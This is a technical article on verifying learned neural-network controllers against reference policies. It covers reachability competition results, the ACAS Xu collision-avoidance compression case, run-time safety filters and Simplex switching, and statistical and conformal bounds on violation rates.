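The quadrotor has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Its three position and three velocity coordinates can each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor always reaches this range in time. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each coordinate started within 0.004 of zero, and covering the original starting set would take a trillion boxes of that size.

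But CORA is not always the strongest tool. It reached no conclusion on the "less robust" double-pendulum controller, which CROWN-Reach verified by splitting the starting set into 225 parts and JuliaReach by splitting it into 72. It is therefore worth trying another tool when the first one fails.

Disproving a specification is much easier than proving it, because one run that violates it is enough. The airplane has as many states as the quadrotor, but its controller violates the specification. Three tools showed this in under seven seconds each. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every coordinate and found a violation within seven control steps.

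The competition used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the set of proved, disproved and undecided cases hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach took 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40 after its developers rewrote some of its libraries.

### Why some systems are harder than others

The benchmarks differ in several ways, so comparing two of them rarely shows why one took longer to verify. For example, JuliaReach took 66 seconds to verify a 300-neuron controller for a cart on a spring, and about 0.1 seconds for each of two 60-neuron controllers for the same cart. But the 300-neuron case also had a larger starting set and covered 20 seconds of the cart's motion instead of five. Results for the same system with only one thing changed are more informative.

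The size of the starting set matters, as JuliaReach's quadrotor result shows. On the cart-pole, CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range of each of the four states to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the volume. Covering the original set would take 81 boxes of that size, and those farther from the center might be harder to verify.

Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Dividing each of the quadrotor's six uncertain coordinates into eight would give 262,144 parts. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 because it divided three coordinates into eight and one into two, and left the other two whole. The number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time, though. Attitude control has six states and took every tool in the table less time than the standard navigation controller, which has four. The starting set for attitude control is 0.01 wide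 in each coordinate, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor.

Network size seems to matter little for controllers this small. The simple car's controller has 500 neurons, but when Akinwande and colleagues first bounded its reachable sets with CLIPPER, only seven could switch between on and off. On these benchmarks, CLIPPER always refined the dynamics instead of the network, because most of the error came from the dynamics.

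Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on a much larger network, an image-based convolutional controller for emergency braking, but analyzing the network added little there. An earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but a simple stopping-distance calculation, which requires no analysis of the network, was enough for 1,105 of those.

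The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control steps, at least ten times as many as any other benchmark in the table. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency. The specification is also unusually strict, so a tool that handled 500 steps fairly well could still fail. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero, although the position and angle can start up to 0.1 away.

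Spacecraft docking has only four states and linear dynamics, yet no tool proved that the spacecraft obeys its speed limit from the full starting set. The limit is 0.2 plus a small multiple of the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification, the only one in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew out of control over time, which would have made a simpler limit hard to prove too, and because JuliaReach proved the same specification with the range of starting velocities halved.

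The small gap between the starting speed and the speed limit probably contributes. At the closest starting position, the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is about 0.396, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit almost immediately. Halving the velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 and widens the gap to about 0.2.

### Training and modeling choices

The navigation benchmark directly tests the effect of the training method. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds, using one of two networks of the same size. One network was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained with a method related to those described earlier, which calculates each update from a whole set of possible states instead of a single state.

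CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller. If an engineer can still retrain the learned policy, making it more robust may help more than using a faster verifier, provided that the retrained policy stays close enough to the reference.

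Whether a system meets its specification can depend on how often the model assumes the controller updates. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that this controller meets the specification. Under immrax's assumption of continuous updates, a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set does not get below 1 by 0.5 seconds.

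Both verdicts can be correct because they apply to different timings. But if such a small change in timing reverses the result, the controller probably has very little clearance, and an engineer should be cautious about relying on the proof. Sasaki and colleagues also report a different outcome for immrax on attitude control, but their table lists a violation while their text describes a proof.

The specification for VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an advisory, but the tools assumed that the pilot always follows one rule. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one. JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration, so its proof for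 this case doesn't cover pilots who choose differently.

### CLIPPER's discrete-time comparison

The discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues used 12 instances from nine of the competition's benchmarks. CLIPPER handled 10 instances, CORA eight and immrax seven, while CROWN-Reach and two mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, handled four each. CORA and CROWN-Reach did better in the competition, where each settled 11 of the same 12 instances and missed only spacecraft docking.

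One reason is that the comparison counts different things as successes. Four of the 12 specifications don't hold in the discrete-time version, and for those a tool gets credit for computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER's 10 successes are therefore six proofs and four computed sets. In the competition, a single run that violated the specification was enough to settle the airplane benchmark, but in this comparison a tool had to compute sets for all 12 states over 20 steps. CLIPPER and immrax did this, but CORA and CROWN-Reach did not.

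The discrete-time system also differs from the continuous-time one because it uses forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate throughout each step. This can be inaccurate when steps are long. For the cart on a spring with steps of 0.5 seconds, Euler integration multiplies the size of the oscillation by about 1.12 per step, or about three over ten steps, while the oscillation of a real frictionless spring would stay the same size. This probably explains why two specifications for the cart fail in discrete time although several tools proved them in continuous time.

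For a third instance with the same cart, Akinwande and colleagues give the time step as one second and report that CLIPPER certified that the cart's position stays between −2 and 2. But with that step, the Euler formula puts the position below −2.3 after three steps, whatever the network does. They may have used a shorter step than the one they state.

They also had to modify some of the tools. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they replaced its integration method and turned off its search for violations. To keep the comparison fair, they checked their settings against each team's competition scripts. For cruise control, they ran CORA at a less precise setting because it crashed at the original one.

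Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to its method, which needs more computation as the number of states and the size of the network grow. The competition results don't fit this explanation well, since CORA verified attitude control in about five seconds and the 12-state quadrotor in 33 seconds. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor. The comparison supports using CLIPPER for discrete-time models, but it doesn't show that CLIPPER can handle larger systems in general.

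CLIPPER's advantage over the mixed-integer tools is clearer, because those tools were designed for discrete time. It verified the simple car in 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took 3,941 and OVERTVerify took 16,348. Those two tools support only four of the 12 instances, mainly because they require ReLU networks.

### Networks verified on their own

Tools can analyze much larger networks when there is no feedback loop. In a separate competition, VNN-COMP, each tool receives a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Errors from one pass through the network never feed into another, and the input region is often very small.

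The largest network described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The docking controller, the largest in the closed-loop competition by this measure, has about 68,000. But parameter count is a misleading measure of difficulty. Some of the properties to be verified for the classifier involve changing a single pixel, and another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Architecture also matters, and the vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers.

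Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,382 and 1,055. Many of the main track's cases involve small networks, including 1,080 cases about two sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters each. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors.

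The competition also shows that verifiers make mistakes. Under the main rules, the judges recorded five wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee its proofs, had 55. When the judges also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of violating the property, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 437 for SobolBox. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. An engineer who needs to prove that ε is at most 0.05 should therefore try to prove a slightly smaller limit, and ideally confirm it with a second tool.

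The ranking may have changed since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next competition, which again used standard file formats and hardware.

### Absolute specifications and deviation

None of the closed-loop benchmarks measures deviation from a reference policy, although at least six of the 12 include a network trained with one. The simple car's network and one of the controllers for the cart on a spring each learned from an MPC, and the attitude controller learned from a known nonlinear controller. The designers trained the pendulum and airplane networks by *behavior cloning*, a form of imitation learning. In each case, the specification limits where the system may go and doesn't mention the reference policy.

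The results therefore can't show how well the networks copied their teachers. The airplane's network violates its specification, but Sasaki and colleagues don't report whether its teacher does too. A more accurate copy wouldn't help if the teacher also leaves the permitted range. If the teacher stays inside, the violation comes from the network's deviation, and reducing ε might fix it. Running the teacher from the same starting state would be an easy way to find out.

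The paired calculation described earlier would turn the quadrotor into a 24-state system with two controllers. No benchmark in the competition has more than 12 states, so paired reachable sets look realistic for systems with up to about six states. Doubling the states may add less computation than expected, because the gap starts at exactly zero and adds no uncertainty to the starting set.

One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with 203,000 parameters stays within a given margin of a simple linear model in each region of its inputs. This measures a kind of deviation, with the linear model as the reference, as in the substitution method described earlier. For a controller too large for closed-loop reachability, an engineer could similarly bound ε first and then use the tube formula, provided the reference's closed loop contracts.

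## Enforcing the bound at run time, with aircraft collision avoidance as the case

A learned policy may stay close to its reference in most of the required region but not all of it. Engineers can have the deployed system check each state or proposed action and overrule the policy where the bound might not hold, instead of retraining the policy until the failures disappear. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why this can be necessary and how large the drawbacks can be.

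### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues an advisory once a second to help its own aircraft (the ownship) avoid another (the intruder). The version discussed here advises turns, whereas VerticalCAS, described earlier, advises climbs and descents. Its five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second.

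The reference policy is a table that gives each advisory a score in each state. A state consists of the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly leaves 120 million states, which take up just over 2 gigabytes. That is still too much for older certified aircraft computers, for which they considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough.

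Julian and colleagues first trained one network with about 600,000 parameters (2.4 megabytes). The best two scores in a state are often close, so small errors can change the advisory. With ordinary squared-error training, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for errors that lower the score of the table's choice or raise the score of another advisory, and the share rose to 90–94%.

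This network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Forty-five small networks therefore replaced it, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Together they are about as large as the single network, but only one runs at a time, so they are slightly faster than the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. The difference is about 21 encounters, so the two look equally safe by this measure. The table is an approved reference, but nobody has proved it collision-free, and it did not prevent every near mid-air collision in these simulations.

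### What proofs about single advisories left open

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove properties of ReLU networks exactly, and used the collision avoidance networks as its case study. One property is that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each property in the study concerns a single output for any input in a given range.

A network could satisfy this property at every step and still cause a collision. If the advisories keep alternating between strong left and strong right, each one commands a turn, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. Whether a sequence of advisories is safe depends on how the aircraft moves between them. Each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so a proof about one network doesn't cover the sequence.

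The properties may not hold even for the reference. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked ten properties from the *Reluplex* study on five tables, one for each previous advisory. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and each counterexample was a real table entry. A perfect copy of the table would therefore violate properties that researchers had proved for some of the networks. However, the networks may have been trained on an earlier version of the table. Each of the five tables has nearly 90 million states, while the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in total.

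### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. They assumed favorable conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

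They worked backward from the collisions. Their method divides all the collision states into small cells, 1,267,200 in the first attempt, and does the following for each cell:

1. For the advisory that led into the cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
2. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points.
3. Keep only the states where a network really issues that advisory, and repeat from there.

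If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision. The search proves or disproves safety for a system that rounds its inputs. To test the original system, Bak and Tran replayed each encounter without rounding and usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

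In one encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path, but the networks turned the ownship back. In another, the ownship was slow, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but this was too late. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

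Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters in level flight, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs, none with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

The result also depends on the range of speeds. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and also with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The first proof took 32 minutes and the second about a minute. Neither covers other speeds, and both check for collisions only once a second.

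Bak and Tran did not run the table from the same starting states, so their results don't show whether the networks' deviation from it caused the collisions. With the slow ownship, the table might also fail to avoid the collision from behind. If the table does avoid it, the deviation caused the collision, and forcing the system to follow the table in that situation would help.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish common collisions from extremely rare ones. To address this, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to find every action the network might take in each cell. They then assume the network takes the worst of these actions and calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This method can account for randomness in how the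 aircraft move if the engineer has a model of it.

### Keeping the table where the network may disagree

The networks are much less accurate when the aircraft needs to turn, which their average accuracy does not show. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the tables and found that they matched 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Different table versions may again explain some of the mismatch, but a deviation bound that fails mainly when the aircraft needs to turn is not very useful.

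*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the networks only where they provably agree with the table. Before deployment, the method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give inside the box is one that the table gives at a corner. In flight, a simple check finds the box that contains the current state. If the network passed on that box, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system looks up the advisory in the *safety net*, the part of the table that it has kept.

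About 87% of the boxes have the same advisory at every corner, and there the network must match the table exactly. In the others, it may output the advisory from any corner. This allows for the disagreements along boundaries described earlier, but someone still has to show that each of those advisories is safe there.

*CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023) reports how many boxes passed for several sets of networks. The smaller problem fixes both aircraft's speeds, and the larger one lets them vary.

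| Networks | Number of boxes | Proved to agree | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 304,000 | 84% | 5 days |
| Adversarially trained | 304,000 | 94% | 17 hours |
| Built with deel-lip | 304,000 | 92% | 26 minutes |
| Original | About 36 million | No result | Over a year |
| Adversarially trained | About 36 million | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Built with deel-lip | About 36 million | 92.9% | 3 days |

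Using deel-lip, a software library for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, made verification about ten times faster on the larger problem and only slightly increased the number of boxes that needed the safety net.

The safety net can take up far more memory than the networks. With the speeds fixed, Damour and colleagues needed under a megabyte to list the boxes where the original networks failed, at 24 bytes per box. When the speeds vary, even the adversarially trained networks fail on about 2.4 million boxes. Listing these the same way, at 40 bytes each, would take almost 100 megabytes, not counting the advisories.

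Boniol and colleagues put the hybrid of networks and safety net at 65 megabytes or more per table, with one of the table's inputs fixed. The table itself takes up 944 megabytes, so the hybrid saves up to 93%. But if each of the five tables needs 65 megabytes, the total is 325 megabytes, well above Julian and colleagues' target of 120.

If the system rounds each input to the nearest table entry before running the network, the safety net can store individual points instead of boxes. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, propose sparse tables that contain only the points where the networks fail. With rounding, running the network on every entry would find all of these points without a verifier. However, rounding also stops the network from interpolating between entries, and Julian and colleagues credit that interpolation for the network's better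 performance in some encounters.

### Compressing the reference exactly

This task may not need a learned policy. Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. When two parts of the graph would give the same outputs, the diagram stores only one of them. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so this reduces each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, or about 12 megabytes for all five. Each diagram gives the same advisory as its table at every entry, so the action deviation is zero.

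The diagrams are also fast. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, a diagram took 7.4 microseconds on average to return an advisory, while a network took 514. The original tables were too large to load on it. These 2026 tests used 10 million randomly generated states on several computing boards, so they measure speed on realistic hardware but not performance in flight.

However, the diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to make one decision about several intruders, or to weigh several possible positions of one intruder when ACAS Xu's sensor readings are uncertain. The networks produce scores, but the hybrid's check compares only advisories, so neither method is guaranteed to reproduce the table's decision in these situations. A bound ε on the error in the networks' scores would help, because it would also limit the error in their total.

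For a single intruder whose position is known, the networks seem hard to justify when an exact copy of the table is this small. The hybrid design is more useful when the reference doesn't compress well or the system needs the scores.

### Limiting the action

When actions are continuous, the system can enforce ε directly. It calculates both policies' actions and moves the learned one toward the reference's until they differ by at most ε:

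u = u_ref + clip(u_learned − u_ref, −ε, ε)

The clip function replaces values below −ε with −ε and values above ε with ε. The bound then holds however large or badly trained the network is, and the tube formula applies without verifying the network. An engineer still has to prove that the reference policy tolerates errors up to ε and that its region is invariant under those errors.

The main drawback is that the reference has to run at every step. For the four-state reactor, this would mean waiting for the slow MPC every time, which defeats the purpose of the network. Limiting the action therefore makes sense only when the learned policy is meant to perform better than the reference, rather than run faster. The limit also restricts how much better the policy can be, since the system cuts back any improvement that requires a larger deviation than the bound allows.

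Clipping can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. In the earlier obstacle example, where the two policies steer ten degrees to opposite sides, an ε of ten degrees would make the clipped action steer straight into the obstacle. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a reference that tolerates ten-degree errors would have to keep further away from obstacles. An engineer therefore has to analyze the reference before choosing ε.

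A wrong model causes a similar problem. If disturbances are larger than the proof assumes, they use up slack that the proof reserved for the learned policy. If the state leaves the verified region, clipping still keeps the action close to the reference policy's, but the reference may no longer be able to recover. Clipping also doesn't work for ACAS Xu's advisories, because an action halfway between a left turn and a right turn isn't useful.

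### Switching to the reference

The *Simplex architecture* leaves the learned policy in control until the state nears the edge of a *recoverable set*, the states from which the reference policy can still keep the system safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues describe the fallback as a simple, formally verified baseline controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues apply the architecture to robots and vehicles controlled by deep learning in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*.

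The proof has to show that the reference keeps the system safe from every state in the set, and that the switch always happens while the state is still inside the set. Suppose the car from the control-envelope example is closing at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and the system checks once a second. The learned policy might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared until the next check. The car would then have closed 11 meters and be approaching at 12 meters per second, so it would need 14.4 meters to stop. The system must therefore switch unless the gap is more than 25.4 meters.

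If the system instead waited until the gap was 20 meters, the limit for coasting in that example, it would hit the other car at about 7 meters per second. A collision can also happen with the right threshold if the model is wrong. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 meters per second squared, switching at 25.4 meters leads to a collision at about 5 meters per second.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) bases a provably correct design on *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set and never falls below zero under the reference policy. The set where it is positive can therefore serve as the recoverable set.

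Switching reduces performance because the system has to prepare for the worst action the learned policy could take. At a gap of 22 meters, the policy might have been about to brake anyway. Checking the action the policy actually proposes is less restrictive. Teuber and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a tool that converts a proved control envelope into a formula for this check. Their verifier lists the regions where a network picks forbidden actions, and this list could also show where a fallback is needed.

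The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If the system returns control as soon as the state is back inside the threshold, the two policies may alternate and make the motion jerky. Waiting for a larger margin avoids this but keeps the slower or more cautious policy in control for longer.

Switching to the reference is useless if it can't recover from the current state. The four-state reactor's network could take the reactor to a state where the fallback MPC can't produce an action because its planning problem has no solution. In the collision with the slow ownship, switching to the table when the intruder comes within range might be too late. Designers therefore have to compute the recoverable set for the reference that will take over, and account for the time it needs to produce its first action.

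### Correcting only unsafe actions

A *safety filter* leaves the learned policy in control, but if an action would take the state out of the recoverable set, the filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps the state inside. In the earlier system, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the state must stay within 1 of zero. If the action can't exceed 0.15 in either direction, the strongest correction at x = 0.75 gives 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, which just holds the state in place. Any further from zero, the state keeps growing in magnitude whatever the controller does, and eventually passes the limit. The recoverable set is therefore the interval from −0.75 to 0.75.

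At x = 0.7, the next state stays in this set only if the action is −0.09 or lower. If the learned policy proposes −0.12, the filter leaves it alone, and if it proposes 0, the filter changes it to −0.09. A filter that enforced only the limit of 1 would allow the state to reach 0.9. From there, even with the strongest correction at every step, the state rises to 0.93, 0.966 and then 1.009, which exceeds the limit.

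In larger systems, the filter usually solves a small optimization problem at each step:

minimize ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

Here, x⁺ is the next state, and h is a *control barrier function*, which is zero at the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside. The constraint allows h to lose at most a fraction γ of its value per step, so h never becomes negative. With h = 0.75 − |x| and γ = 1, the constraint gives the filter in the example. With γ = 0.5, the action at x = 0.7 must be −0.115 or lower, so the filter intervenes earlier.

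The engineer has to prove that at every state in the set, at least one permitted action satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the filter's problem may have no solution. Allowing for disturbances makes the set smaller. In the example, allowing for disturbances of up to 0.05 would reduce the set to states within 0.5 of zero, and the learned policy would lose a third of its operating range even when no disturbance occurs.

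An error in the model can make the filter allow states from which the system can't recover. If the real system grows by 25% per step instead of the modeled 20%, its recoverable set extends only to 0.6. The filter still allows states up to 0.75, but beyond 0.6 even the strongest action can't stop the state from growing. A filter that relies on a learned model therefore needs a bound on that model's error.

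Safety filters and Simplex switching do not bound how far the learned policy deviates from the reference. The policy can behave completely differently from the reference as long as the system stays inside the recoverable set. Like a control envelope, these methods suit an engineer who needs only safety. Limiting how far the action can differ from the reference's preserves more of the reference's other behavior, such as smooth motion or low fuel use.

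## Statistical bounds where proof is out of reach

Proving a worst-case bound requires a model of the environment and a network small enough to analyze. Without these, an engineer can still run the learned policy many times and estimate a limit on how often it breaks a rule.

### Counting clean trials

If a policy violates a limit in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 4,603 clean trials in a row would be less than 1%. After that many clean trials, we can therefore say with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n clean trials we can say that the rate is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence, or about 3/n with 95%.

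To support the claim that a policy's violation rate is below 1 in a million, testers need about 4.6 million trials without a violation, which takes 53 days at one second per trial. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 6.6 million. Such low rates matter for widely used policies, because a policy that acts a million times a day could cause up to 1,000 violations a day at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

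These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of states. By contrast, the grid method in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* needs about 4,096 times as many points to halve the spacing in a 12-state system. But a sample with no failures doesn't show where the remaining failures are.

The trials have to be independent. Each state in a run depends on the one before, so a whole run counts as one trial, however many steps it has. The trials also have to resemble actual use. If engineers draw starting states uniformly but the real system often starts in difficult states, the tests underestimate the violation rate. We can correct for this if we know how much the two distributions differ. For example, if no starting state is more than five times as likely in use as in the tests, the violation rate in use is at most five times the rate under the test distribution.

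### When some runs fail

Hertneck and colleagues introduced this kind of test with the two-state reactor described earlier, counting the runs in which the network stayed close enough to the MPC. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true pass rate is at least

observed pass rate − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For their 34,980 runs and 99% confidence, the amount subtracted is 0.87 percentage points, which lowers the observed 99.87% to their target of 99.0%.

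The margin is this large because Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, which is very small when only 0.13% of runs fail. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, from November 2026, instead uses the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which subtracts

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the observed results. If every run passes, σ² is zero and only the second term remains, which shrinks much faster as n grows.

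Both inequalities also work for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. For pass/fail results, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. It finds the failure rate at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed. The table compares the three methods at 99% confidence.

| Method | Clean runs needed to support a failure rate below 0.1% | Limit on the failure rate from Hertneck and colleagues' runs |
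|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 4,603 | 0.18% |
| Empirical Bernstein | About 12,400 | 0.23% |
| Hoeffding | About 2.65 million | 1.0% |

The November 2026 paper tests a network that copies an MPC for an unstable system with two states. The target was a 90% pass rate at 99.999% confidence. Of 100,000 runs, 90.95% passed, which gives a lower limit on the pass rate of 90.47% with Bernstein's method and 90.17% with Hoeffding's. With 10,000 runs, the limits are 89.3% and 88.5%, both below the target. Bernstein's method improves only slightly on Hoeffding's here because a 9% failure rate already makes the results fairly variable.

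This high failure rate measures deviation from the MPC, not danger. A run fails if any of the five planned actions at any step is off by more than 0.00026. In a separate test, all 500,000 simulated runs reached the target without breaking a limit. At the same confidence, the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1 in 43,000 on the rate of actual violations. An engineer who only needs safety should therefore count violations directly, which is also faster because checking deviation requires solving the MPC's optimization problem at every step of every run.

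*Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes a similar case from 2020. The developers struggled to pass the Hoeffding test at high probability levels, but their network worked well in practice and ran 200 times faster than the original controller.

Repeating a test until it succeeds weakens the guarantee. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs if the network misses the target, then checks again, and eventually retrains the network and starts over. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly passing a bad network, ten checks have up to a 10% chance of passing one. The November 2026 procedure reduces this problem by testing a network that passes again on a fresh set of runs, which it must also pass. It also allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance of error per test, so the chance of an error in ten tests is at most 1 in 10,000.

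### Limiting how much more likely an action can become

Testing a policy means running it, which may be unacceptable if it could hurt someone. When both policies choose actions at random, with known probabilities, an engineer can limit the learned policy's risk before it has acted at all. Suppose that in every situation, the learned policy is at most β times as likely as the reference to take any given action. If ℓ(x, a) is the loss from action a in situation x, and is never negative, then

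Σ π_learned(a|x)·ℓ(x, a) ≤ β · Σ π_ref(a|x)·ℓ(x, a)

where the sums run over all actions. The learned policy's expected loss is therefore at most β times the reference's, provided that both face the same situations. If the reference violates a rule 0.1% of the time and β is 20, the learned policy violates it at most 2% of the time. It reaches 2% only if it makes every harmful action 20 times as likely.

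This bound doesn't require a model of the environment, a measure of distance between actions, or knowledge of which actions are harmful. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, uses the same idea. It ranks the reference's possible actions by estimated reward and chooses at random from a top fraction, measured by the reference's probabilities. If that fraction is 5%, no action can be more than 20 times as likely as under the reference, however wrong the reward estimates are. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, which might accidentally cause a crash if it simply maximized expected winnings.

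The factor β is often too pessimistic, because the learned policy may avoid harmful actions instead of favoring them. We can estimate the learned policy's expected loss from the reference's past data by multiplying each recorded loss by the likelihood ratio for that action and taking the average. Suppose the reference committed 10 violations in 10,000 actions. The estimate is 0.05% if the learned policy is half as likely as the reference to take each of those 10 actions, and 2% if it is 20 times as likely.

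An engineer might compute this estimate for many candidate policies and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe. This selection favors candidates whose estimates are too low by chance, so the chosen policy is probably riskier than estimated.

### Conformal policy control

*Conformal* methods use held-out data to set a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming a particular statistical model. Prinster and colleagues use one to choose β while accounting for the selection problem. Their method, conformal policy control, has five steps:

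1. Run the safe policy and record the situations, actions and losses. Set some of these records aside for calibration.
2. Train an optimized policy by any method.
3. Declare the largest acceptable average loss, α. The safe policy must already meet this limit.
4. Use the calibration records to choose β.
5. Deploy a policy between the safe and optimized ones, as determined by β.

For each action, the method takes the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. For example, with three actions and β = 10:

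| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 9% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Rescaling doubles every probability, so action C ends up 20 times as likely as under the safe policy, even though β is 10. To apply the simple inequality to the deployed policy, an engineer must therefore use 20 rather than 10.

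To choose β, the method starts with a small value and increases it. At each value, it calculates a weighted average loss over the calibration records, using their likelihood ratios as weights, and an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight a new action could have. It stops when the average exceeds α and keeps the previous value.

Suppose α is 5% and 3 of 100 calibration records are violations. At the smallest β, every record has weight 1, so the average is (3 + 1)/101, or 4.0%. At a larger β, the three violations and the imaginary record might each have weight 2 while the others stay at 1. The average is then 8/105, or 7.6%, so this β is too large.

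Starting from the safe end matters because risk doesn't necessarily rise steadily with β. A larger value might look safe by chance even though smaller ones failed, but the method stops before reaching it.

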